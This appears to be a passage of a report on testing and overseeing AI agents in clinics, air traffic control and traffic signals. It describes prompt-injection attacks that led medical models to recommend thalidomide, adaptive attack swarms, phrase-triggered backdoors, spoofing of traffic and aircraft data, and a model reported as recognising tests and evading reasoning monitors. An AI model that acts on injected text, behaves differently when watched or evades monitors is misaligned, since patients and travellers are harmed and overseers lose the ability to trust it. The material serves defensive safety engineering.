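MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data on some products from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot should give the agency evidence that no benchmark can provide, but patients are using the agent before its safety has been established.

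### Clinical agents with real patients

One of the largest studies of a language model in live care took place at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 patient visits. The tool checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it finds a problem, and the clinician decides how to respond.

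Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These reductions are useful, and they come from ordinary clinics rather than an examination. But the reviewers worked from the written notes, so some of the difference may come from better note-taking. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

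AI Consult can only raise an alert. AMIE, a conversational agent from Google, has more freedom because it decides what to ask. In *A Prospective Clinical Feasibility Study of a Conversational Diagnostic AI in an Ambulatory Primary Care Clinic* (2026), it interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent-care appointments. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found its diagnoses about as good as the doctors', but thought the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

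With 100 conversations and no stops, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of stops. If a health service held a million such conversations a year, up to 30,000 might need someone to step in. The study therefore does not support removing the supervisors. It also had no comparison group, and it achieved its purpose of finding out whether a larger trial would be feasible and safe.

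UpDoc reached the market without a clinical study because a fixed rule chooses the dose. That argument does not apply to AMIE, because the agent's purpose is to hold the conversation.

### From simulated junctions to real streets

An agent can learn to control traffic signals by practising on millions of simulated cars, often with impressive results. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), an agent at a single simulated junction reduced average delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timings. The reduction was 34.4% compared with actuated control, in which detectors in the road extend or shorten the green light, and this figure matters more for a city that already has detectors.

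The paper describes the approach as suitable for real-world use because it respects realistic limits on signal timing and doesn't need to know future traffic. It also calls the results statistically reliable because they barely changed across five training runs with different random seeds. This shows that training works consistently in this simulator, but if the simulator models drivers inaccurately, all five agents will have learned from the same error.

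A small error in a simulator can lead an agent to learn behaviour that fails on the street. For example, the lights at a junction of two roads might take 5 seconds to change, and the simulator might assume that waiting cars start leaving as soon as the light turns green, one every 2 seconds. If the agent gives each road 10 seconds of green in turn, five cars get through every 30 seconds, or 600 an hour on each road. This is enough for traffic of 550 cars an hour and keeps waits short, so the agent learns to switch often. But real drivers take about 2 seconds to start moving, so only four cars get through each time, or 480 an hour, and the queue on each road grows by 70 cars an hour. With 40-second greens, the delay would take up a much smaller share of the green time, and each road could handle 760 cars an hour.

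Researchers have known about this gap for years, and *The Real Deal* (2022) reviews the obstacles to using trained signal agents on real streets. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), Müller, Rangras and colleagues wrote that most work in the field used simplified simulations. They built LemgoRL, which combines a realistic model of traffic in the German town of Lemgo with a separate unit that makes the agent's signals comply with all regulations and safety requirements. This narrows the gap, but measuring it requires running the same trained agent in the simulator and at the junction and comparing the delays, which few published studies have done.

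Surtrac's trial in Pittsburgh ran on real streets, but it provides little evidence about this problem because Surtrac plans from live sensor data instead of learning a policy in a simulator. A city testing a trained agent could still, as in the Pittsburgh trial, place a conventional controller and a conflict monitor between the agent and the lights. The city could then measure real delays without relying on the simulator for safety.

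### Where tests mislead

Simulators usually leave out the events that matter most, because their designers don't think of them or have no data on them. Bluebird's digital twin can include radio failures and cabin decompressions, but Pepper and colleagues say someone has to set each one up by hand.

Some failures depend on events too unusual for anyone to set up in a test. On 8 September 2026, London's controllers lost some of their flight data, and more than 2,000 flights were delayed, cancelled or diverted. NATS (2026) traced the failure to an old, unknown software defect that appeared only when several very specific events coincided. The defect had an exposure window of about one millisecond (Harding, *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos*, 2026). If such a window opened once an hour, an event arriving at a random moment would have a one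 in 3.6 million chance of falling inside it. The regulator is reviewing why nobody found the defect earlier (Xinhua, *Software defect blamed for major British air traffic disruption*, 2026).

Although the software that failed was not an agent, an agent working in London that day would have faced a situation its examination did not cover. Controllers had to arrange each handover with neighbouring centres manually, whereas in Bluebird's exercises those arrangements are already in place. The human controllers had practised for this. They still had radar and radio, and they kept aircraft apart by limiting how many entered the airspace.

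A language model's training data may also include the exam questions. Suppose an agent can answer 80% of the questions in a 1,000-question medical benchmark without having memorised any answers. If it has memorised the answers to 300 of them, it will score 86%. Developers can write new questions and keep them secret, as NATS does with its examination exercises, but even a secret test becomes less reliable when it is reused. Hawk's developers improved it after reading detailed reports on its first examination. If it was then tested on the same three exercises in August, some of the improvement may apply only to those exercises. Bluebird's researchers plan to publish an open set of scenarios, which will let other teams compare their agents fairly, but future models will then be able to train on the test.

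A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model released that month. The model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the agent will meet in use. If a triage agent can tell test patients from real ones and is more careful with the test patients, then 30,000 tests without a failure put no limit on how often it fails with real patients, and more testing can't fix this. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar without AI when it detected the conditions of an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls.

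OpenAI found signs that the model can recognise a test, but these don't show that it would treat patients worse than test cases. Testers could check by taking real messages from shadow operation, having staff write imitations with the same medical facts, and comparing the agent's advice on the two sets. If the advice differs, the benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to the agent's behaviour in the clinic. If it doesn't, testers have some evidence that the scores carry over, although the model could be responding to a clue that both sets share. Hawk doesn't pose this risk, because anyone can read its rules and confirm that none of them depends on whether the traffic is real.

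### Treating an agent like a licensed professional

The best argument for examining agents like people comes from Hawk and Falcon. Carvell and colleagues' examination revealed a dangerous habit that the obvious safety measure would have missed, and it showed the developers what to change. Controllers and doctors have spent decades working out good practice, much of which has never been quantified. Carvell and colleagues argue that this is why expert assessors have to be involved.

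Professional licences are also limited, and similar limits would suit agents. A controller qualifies for particular sectors, and a new doctor works under supervision before practising alone. A hospital could let an agent draft prescriptions for one ward before letting it do so for another.

But examinations for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for agents. An assessor can forgive a trainee's isolated mistake because the trainee was probably nervous and will learn from it. A rule-based agent will repeat the mistake wherever it is used until someone changes the rule. It is therefore sensible to find the cause of any error by an agent, even one that would not fail a trainee. Suppliers can also change the model behind an agent, so a licence would have to apply to one version, and someone would have to decide which changes require a new examination.

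An agent can sit 10,000 examinations in a simulator, far more than any trainee controller could. Its results also apply to every identical copy, whereas a good result for one trainee proves nothing about the next. Examining agents only as we examine people, with three exercises and an interview, would waste these advantages. Expert assessors can judge a small number of runs closely and work out what counts as unsafe. Developers can then turn as much of that judgement as possible into automatic checks and run them on hundreds of thousands of cases. Carvell and colleagues have started on this by developing numerical measures and checking them against the instructors' feedback.

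## Protecting agents against attack

Automatic checks on hundreds of thousands of cases cover only the situations that testers thought of, and an attacker can look for others. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software. An intruder in a medical records database can read the records, but someone who can influence an agent that orders drugs can change what patients take. That person may not need to break into anything, because the agent acts on messages and documents that outsiders help to write.

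### Why failure rates don't describe an attacker

The heading agent's safety target allows about one dangerous proposal in 130,000. At 40 proposals an hour, that is one every 3,250 hours, and because it comes at a random moment, the controller will probably catch it. An attacker who discovers which false radar positions lead to a dangerous heading can trigger one at any time, and will choose the controller's busiest hour. Under such an attack, the failure rate and the assumption that controllers catch 99% of dangerous proposals no longer apply.

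An attacker can also save effort by choosing when to interfere. In a simulation of a trained air traffic agent, *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022) found that interfering at selected moments caused as many collisions as interfering at every step, with a quarter as many interventions.

Attackers can also keep trying, so an engineer who planned around the success rate of a single attempt could badly underestimate the risk. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's inputs that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an older language model, on coding tasks, the attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at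 least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others.

### False positions and false alarms

Aircraft get much of their position data from satellites. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with fake ones that give a wrong position or time. The airline association IATA recorded 67% more jamming incidents and 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Better reporting may explain some of the increase.

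Spoofing can endanger an aircraft even when its own equipment works correctly. A terrain warning system that receives a false position may compare it with the map and tell the crew to climb to avoid a mountain that isn't there. EASA asks airlines to report these steep climbs, which crews make without coordinating with controllers and which could take them into another aircraft's path. A pilot may have time to doubt the warning, but an agent that flies the recovery itself would climb without questioning it.

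Collision warnings can be false too. On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received alerts about aircraft that did not exist. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at least a dozen flights received them within four hours and that some crews broke off their landings. Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy for testing anti-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one aircraft warning systems use (Fortune, 2025). The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*, but House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA had found that the Secret Service operated the equipment outside the agreed requirements.

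If Cruz is right, nobody meant any harm, but a deliberate attack could look the same from the cockpit. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had warned of the weakness that January. Its *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025) explains that TCAS relies on untrusted inputs and that an attacker could manipulate or disable the system.

### False reports to traffic signals

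Some adaptive traffic signals set their timing using the position and speed that cars broadcast. One such system, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, cut total delay by 26.6% in trials at real junctions. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2018) simulated what would happen if a single car sent it false reports.

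Total delay rose by as much as 68.1%. If drivers lose 100 hours at a junction without the system, they lose about 73 with it and up to 123 with it under attack, so the city would have been better off without it. One car among a hundred or more could have this much influence because of a compromise in the design. Roadside computers had only a few seconds to make each plan, so the developers limited how far ahead the algorithm looked, which gave some individual reports far too much weight.

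Faster computers would help, but they would not fix a second weakness. Until nearly all cars send reports, the system has to estimate where the non-reporting cars are, and false reports can distort that estimate. In a simulation of a real junction with an hour of recorded traffic, queues for the left turn spilled over and blocked whole approaches. About 22% of cars then took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

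The signal hardware still enforced limits such as the minimum green time, so the direct harm was delay.

### Text that changes a clinical decision

Attackers can manipulate clinical agents through the text those agents read. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models as they advised simulated patients in 12 scenarios. In half of the 216 conversations, the researchers added hidden text that argued for an unsuitable treatment. The models recommended that treatment in 102 of those 108 conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 without the hidden text.

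In one scenario, a pregnant woman had nausea and the treatment was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. Two models recommended it every time and the third always refused. A refined attack on three stronger models led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to do so in four. Five runs are too few to show how often the attack would succeed against each model. All six models are now old. The attack also works only if the attacker has already compromised software between the patient and the model.

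Malicious text in a patient's record is harder to block, because the record comes from many people and systems. Having a group of agents discuss the case may not give much more protection than using a single agent. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one misleading passage to each of a set of medical exam questions and counted how often a correct answer changed to the one the attacker wanted. With one language model, this happened in 26.8% of cases for a group and 28.7% for a single agent. With another, the group did worse, at 60.9% against 52.2%.

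Discussion between the agents didn't reliably help because they had all read the same passage, which makes this a common-cause failure. In the weaker group, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds of cases with one.

### Altered models and tools

A hospital's agent may depend on a model from one company and tools from several others, and an attacker may find it easier to tamper with one of these than to attack the agent directly. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* deals partly with attacks that change a medical model through further training. Ordinary tests may not reveal such a change. A model that gives dangerous advice only when a message contains one unusual phrase could pass thousands of test cases that don't include the phrase.

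Tools raise a similar problem. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) built agents that write hospital reports and considered what a compromised tool supplier could do to them. The safer of the two designs gives each agent a fixed list of tools, so it would block any that the supplier added, but it would not detect that a tool already on the list had started to behave differently. Kearns did not test this attack, so its success rate is unknown. A hospital could accept only tool versions that it has checked, but it would then have to check every update.

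### Threat analysis, permissions and signatures

Engineers can start from the unsafe commands in the hazard analysis. For each one, they ask which input could cause it and who is able to change that input:

| Unsafe action | Input that could cause it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The heading agent turns one aircraft towards another | Aircraft positions | Someone with a suitable radio transmitter |
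| A signal agent starves one road until its queue blocks the junction | Reports from cars | The owner of one car, or someone who has compromised it |
| A clinical agent recommends a drug that the patient must not take | Notes, documents and tool results | Anyone whose text reaches the record, or a tool supplier |

This analysis shows where to spend effort, but it misses any input that nobody thinks to list.

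The next step is to give each agent only the tools and data it needs, a principle called least privilege. Using five small language models, Kearns compared a single agent that had every tool with a redesign that split the work between several restricted agents. Attacks that aimed beyond the report itself, such as those meant to disclose records or misuse tools, succeeded 21.7% of the time against the single agent and 2.5% of the time against the redesign. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still tried to use the forbidden tool but was blocked by the fixed list of permitted tools, so the protection did not depend on the model recognising the attack.

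Restricting tools did almost nothing to stop attacks that placed false text in the record to change the diagnosis. These attacks succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after it. An agent that writes reports has to be able to write a diagnosis, so its permissions must allow it to do so.

Engineers then authenticate messages, usually with digital signatures that show who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Aircraft position broadcasts and most civil satellite-navigation signals lack this protection, and adding it would mean changing equipment around the world. In August, CISA (2026) published an advisory on vulnerabilities in a data link that carries text messages between controllers and pilots. The heading agent only advises a controller, but a version that sent headings directly to the cockpit would need a secure link.

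A signature doesn't show that a message is true. In the Michigan study, every false report had a valid signature, because the attacker controlled a properly registered car.

### Comparing independent sources

Engineers check whether a signed message is true by comparing it with a source the sender doesn't control. EASA advises crews to check their position against ground beacons when they suspect spoofing, and asks air traffic providers to keep those beacons running. EASA also looks for aircraft whose reported positions imply impossible speeds. An aircraft that appears to move five nautical miles in ten seconds would be flying at 1,800 knots, so the data must be wrong. But if the false position drifts by only a few hundred feet at a time, the speed looks normal, and only a separate source can reveal the error.

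Chen and colleagues doubt that checking only the cars' reports would work, since an attacker can invent a journey that looks ordinary. They recommend comparing the reports with data from detectors under the road, which many junctions already have, or from cameras. Shen, Wan and colleagues developed this idea further using roadside sensors in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*.

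The sources have to be independent for the fact in question. Two radars can measure an aircraft's position separately but still get its height from the same onboard transponder. If the transponder is wrong, both radars will report the same wrong height.

Sakib and colleagues asked models that had followed a false passage in clinical text to check it against the patient's symptoms and test results. The models then rejected the passage in 84–89% of cases. The defence built on this check separates findings from judgements such as diagnoses and recommendations, removes any judgement that the findings don't support, and has the agents decide again. It reduced attack success on the exam questions to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and lowered accuracy without an attack by at most 0.4 percentage points.

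The defence was less effective when agents wrote free-text advice. In tests on cases from *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark that scores the clinical harm from prompt injection, it reduced harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%, which is still far too many. An attacker could also add an invented finding to the record instead of a judgement. For example, the check may accept a false potassium result as evidence.

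### Separating data from instructions

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow only trusted instructions, which has helped. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 model in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

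These results depend on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind researchers then had 16 AI agents search for new attacks and share notes, with up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. The other six each did so in between 1 and 10.

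The same model withstood every scenario for 150 attempts when the attacking agents used weaker Gemini models, but for only 87 when they used Gemini 4 Argon itself. A hospital's test result can therefore go out of date when attackers gain access to a better model, even if the hospital has not changed its agent.

The 66% does not estimate how often a hospital's defences would hold, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model and their attacks asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. Hundreds of attempts might also attract attention, although an attacker could practise on a private copy of the agent. Still, the result shows that even the most resistant model in the study remained vulnerable to prompt injection after training. No known training method eliminates this vulnerability. *RAISED* (2026), a training defence, makes claims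 only about attacks written in advance, not about attackers who adapt. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

Developers can get firmer guarantees from the software around the model. Kearns describes CaMeL, which plans the steps of a task from the user's request and does not let retrieved text change them. If a doctor asks for a summary of a record, a note in that record cannot make the agent send an email. CaMeL provides provable guarantees of this kind and completed most tasks in a standard test, though with some loss of usefulness. It does not stop a false diagnosis in the record from appearing in the summary, which may be the more dangerous outcome in a hospital.

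### When inputs cannot be trusted

If the sources disagree and the agent cannot determine which is right, it needs a safe mode. The heading agent can stop showing headings and warn the air traffic controller, a traffic signal controller can return to fixed timings, and a triage agent can pass the patient to a nurse. A runtime monitor can make the switch, provided the attacker cannot feed it the same false data.

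At the Michigan junction, returning to the old signal timings would have cut drivers' lost time from 123 hours to about 100. The city would have lost the benefit of the agent but avoided the extra harm.

An attacker can trigger a safe mode deliberately. If one false signal shuts down the heading agent, an attacker could shut it down in every sector during the busiest hour of the day. Making the agent slower to shut down would prevent that but give real attacks more time to work. Sometimes there is no good safe mode. A crew that switches off TCAS because of false alerts also loses its last automatic warning of a real collision.

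### What regulators require

For aircraft, the main security standard is DO-326A, which Europe publishes as ED-202A. It covers intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. Applicants identify how someone could interfere with the aircraft's systems, rate each case by its effect on safety, add protections and show that they work. The process runs alongside the ordinary safety assessment and uses its severity classes. The standard dates from 2014, before language-model agents existed, so applicants have to work out how it applies to text that an agent might obey.

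The European Part-IS rules apply to organisations rather than aircraft designs. Airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic providers and others must manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety, and detect, report and recover from incidents. The rules have applied to air traffic providers since February 2026. A provider using the heading agent would have to include the agent's radar feed and suppliers when meeting these duties.

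Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. In its guidance on device cybersecurity, the FDA asks manufacturers to analyse threats to the whole system and to rate security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents are a poor guide to the probability of future attacks. The FDA cites this guidance in the clearance summary for UpDoc, the insulin app.

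The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper goes further for generative AI but is not binding. One of its proposed benchmark elements tests whether a device stays within its limits under prompt injection and other manipulation. Innolitics notes that a device would also fail this test by refusing too much, so a developer couldn't pass by making a triage agent reject every unusual message.

### Fast patches and slow approval

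Once a vulnerability becomes public, attackers may exploit it within days. Releasing a patch can help them, because they can study it to find the flaw in systems that haven't installed it. But a patch changes software that someone has verified and approved. On an aircraft, engineers have to work out what the change affects, repeat the relevant tests, obtain approval and install the new version on every aircraft. Such changes can take years. The improved TCAS became mandatory on existing European airliners more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision.

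Patching without enough testing is dangerous too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

The FDA eases the conflict by generally not requiring a new clearance for patches that only strengthen security. This works for a flaw in a network component, which engineers can replace without affecting how a device calculates a dose. It works much less well for a language model, because retraining the model to resist a new kind of prompt injection can also change its answers to patients unconnected with the attack. The developers would then need to repeat their clinical tests, with physicians judging every case again.

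Developers can avoid some of this by keeping the protections outside the model. They can then update a filter or a list of permitted tools in a day or two and check that ordinary cases still give the same results. They can also test reduced versions of the agent before release. A hospital that discovers an attack could immediately withdraw the agent's permission to order drugs and let it only draft orders for a doctor to sign. This is safe only if developers already have evidence that the agent and doctors work well together in that mode.

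## Making human oversight work

A hospital that lets an agent draft drug orders for a doctor to sign relies on the doctor to notice the wrong ones. The heading agent's safety target depends on people even more, because it assumes that controllers catch 99% of dangerous proposals. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Developers who count a person as a safeguard need evidence that the person can stop a wrong action and usually will.

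### What an overseer needs

The person overseeing an agent needs enough time to check its proposals. If a controller takes 30 seconds to check a heading properly and the agent proposes 40 an hour, checking takes 20 minutes of every hour. She doesn't have that much time on a busy afternoon, so she will start accepting headings that look reasonable at a glance.

The person overseeing an agent also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. A controller can compare a heading with her radar screen, but a doctor who reads only the agent's summary of a patient's record can't notice an allergy that the summary leaves out. The overseer must also have the skill to judge what she sees, which a patient asking a triage agent about chest pain usually lacks.

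The person overseeing an agent also needs the authority to reject its recommendations. A nurse who has to justify every rejection to a manager, but not her acceptances, will reject less often than she should. Finally, the person needs a workable alternative. If an agent has run a busy sector for an hour and then fails, a controller may see at once that its plan is bad but have no plan of her own for twenty aircraft.

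If any of these is missing, the others may not help.

### How often a wrong proposal gets through

Suppose an agent drafts 10,000 prescriptions and 2% are wrong. The doctor who checks them misses 10% of the wrong ones. The share of prescriptions that are wrong and reach a patient is the agent's error rate multiplied by the doctor's miss rate:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

If an agent gets 2% of prescriptions wrong and the doctor checking them misses 10% of the errors, 20 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000 reach patients. If the developers cut the agent's error rate to 0.5% and the doctor still misses 10%, the number falls to 5. But if she has come to trust the agent and now misses 60%, it rises to 30, and patients are worse off than before the agent improved.

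This effect is limited because the doctor can't miss more errors than the agent makes. Once the agent is wrong in fewer than 20 cases in 10,000, patients are safer than they were at the start even if nobody checks its work. The danger is greatest when an agent is reliable enough that people trust it but still makes too many errors to work alone.

The miss rate can rise even if the doctor stays equally careful. Of the 200 wrong prescriptions in the original example, suppose 180 are obvious, such as a dose ten times too high, and she misses 2% of those. The other 20 are subtle, and she misses 80%. About 20 errors get through in total, which is the 10% miss rate. If the developers then fix every obvious error, the agent makes 90% fewer mistakes, but 16 of the remaining 20 still reach patients, so the harm falls by less than a fifth.

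### Why people miss rare errors

Attention also declines when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Making the tools 50 times rarer therefore cut the number missed by a factor of only about 12. The exact figures won't apply to a hospital, because looking for a tool in a picture is much simpler than checking a prescription, and the volunteers did it for hours rather than years.

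People who have other work to do are especially likely to stop checking. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers perform two manual flying tasks in a simple simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. Volunteers who only had to watch the engines noticed nearly all the failures. A controller supervising the heading agent is in a similar position to the volunteers who missed the most failures, because the agent's reliability is steady and the controller has plenty of other work.

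Developers can't easily measure controllers' miss rate in service. At one dangerous proposal every 3,250 hours, a controller who spends 1,500 hours a year at her screen would see one about every two years. Developers could plant wrong proposals in a simulator, but by the rule of three, controllers would have to catch 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. Fitting that many errors into a reasonable time would also make them common, which would keep controllers more alert than they are at work. The 99% catch rate in the heading agent's target is therefore an assumption that would be very hard to confirm.

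### Controllers with automated help

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft in simulated traffic. When the tool worked, the controllers performed better and had less mental work. In a second experiment, the tool failed to warn of one conflict, and controllers were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the tool.

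Trapsilawati, Qu and colleagues (2015) tested a tool closer to the heading agent, one that suggests how to resolve conflicts. Twelve students with knowledge of air traffic control worked under four conditions: with a reliable tool, with an unreliable tool under high time pressure, with an unreliable tool under low time pressure, and with no tool. They did best with the reliable tool, but they resolved conflicts better with the unreliable one than with none. They did better under high time pressure than under low, which the researchers had not expected.

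The two results may differ because the errors were of different kinds. A person who receives a bad suggestion still knows there is a conflict and can look at it, whereas a person who receives no warning has no reason to look. If so, the rule that controllers must not rely on the heading agent to detect conflicts matters more than any instruction to check its headings carefully. But a short experiment with a dozen students can't show what professionals would do after a year with the tool.

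Controllers also reject good advice. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks like They Think?* (2014), Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how 16 controllers resolved simulated conflicts. They later showed the same controllers some of these solutions, disguised as a machine's advice, and at other times showed them a colleague's different solution instead. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly than a colleague's, but still rejected some of their own. They may therefore make little use of an agent that proposes safe but unusual headings. They may also check an agent too little if it imitates their habits, because its mistakes will look familiar.

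### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays were. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

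| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. A hospital that assigned the checking to junior staff, assuming the AI had done the difficult part, would be relying on the people least able to catch its errors.

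Training in AI doesn't eliminate automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

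Both experiments contained far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate, and no real patient depended on the answers. They show that wrong advice misleads doctors, but not whether doctors do worse overall with advice than without it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) tested this in *Automation Bias: Empirical Results Assessing Influencing Factors*, giving 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios and recording each decision before and after computer advice that was right 70% of the time. In 13.1% of cases the doctor changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 5.2% a right answer to a wrong one. The advice helped on balance, but the doctors would have done better if they had recognised when to ignore it.

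### Losing the skill to work without AI

Overseers also have to keep the skill that checking requires, and may lose it if the agent does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but continued to do some examinations without it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

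Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the drop is real, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

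The study was observational, so it can show that detection fell after AI was introduced but not that AI caused the fall. The centres were also busier in the second period, doing 1,382 colonoscopies with and without AI, 74% more than in the first, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which is also lower than the old rate without it. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined and the AI made up for only part of the loss, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could produce the same pattern.

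Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which doctors get the AI and then testing all of them without it. Until someone does, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how quickly they lose skill. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears.

Different skills may fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble with tasks like keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. Those are the skills an overseer needs most. A control centre could maintain them by scheduling regular shifts without the heading agent, though traffic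 would be less efficient during those shifts.

### SMART and the FAA's review chain

The United States now relies on human review for an AI tool that covers most of its high-altitude traffic. In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The contract includes SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which predicts congestion and recommends changes to schedules and routes. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) lists the aims as fewer delays, better traffic flow and more capacity.

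The company already had a similar product, Flyways, which Alaska Airlines has used since 2021 to suggest routes to dispatchers, the staff who plan flights from the ground. The airline reports saving about a million gallons of fuel a year. A manager there said it took a while to convince dispatchers that the software was a decision aid and wouldn't "run rogue" (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*). An airline that accepts a bad suggestion mainly affects its own flights, but the FAA manages everyone's, so its mistakes could affect many airlines.

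The FAA began using SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and send recommendations to the agency's command center in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities. Managers there decide whether to act on them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

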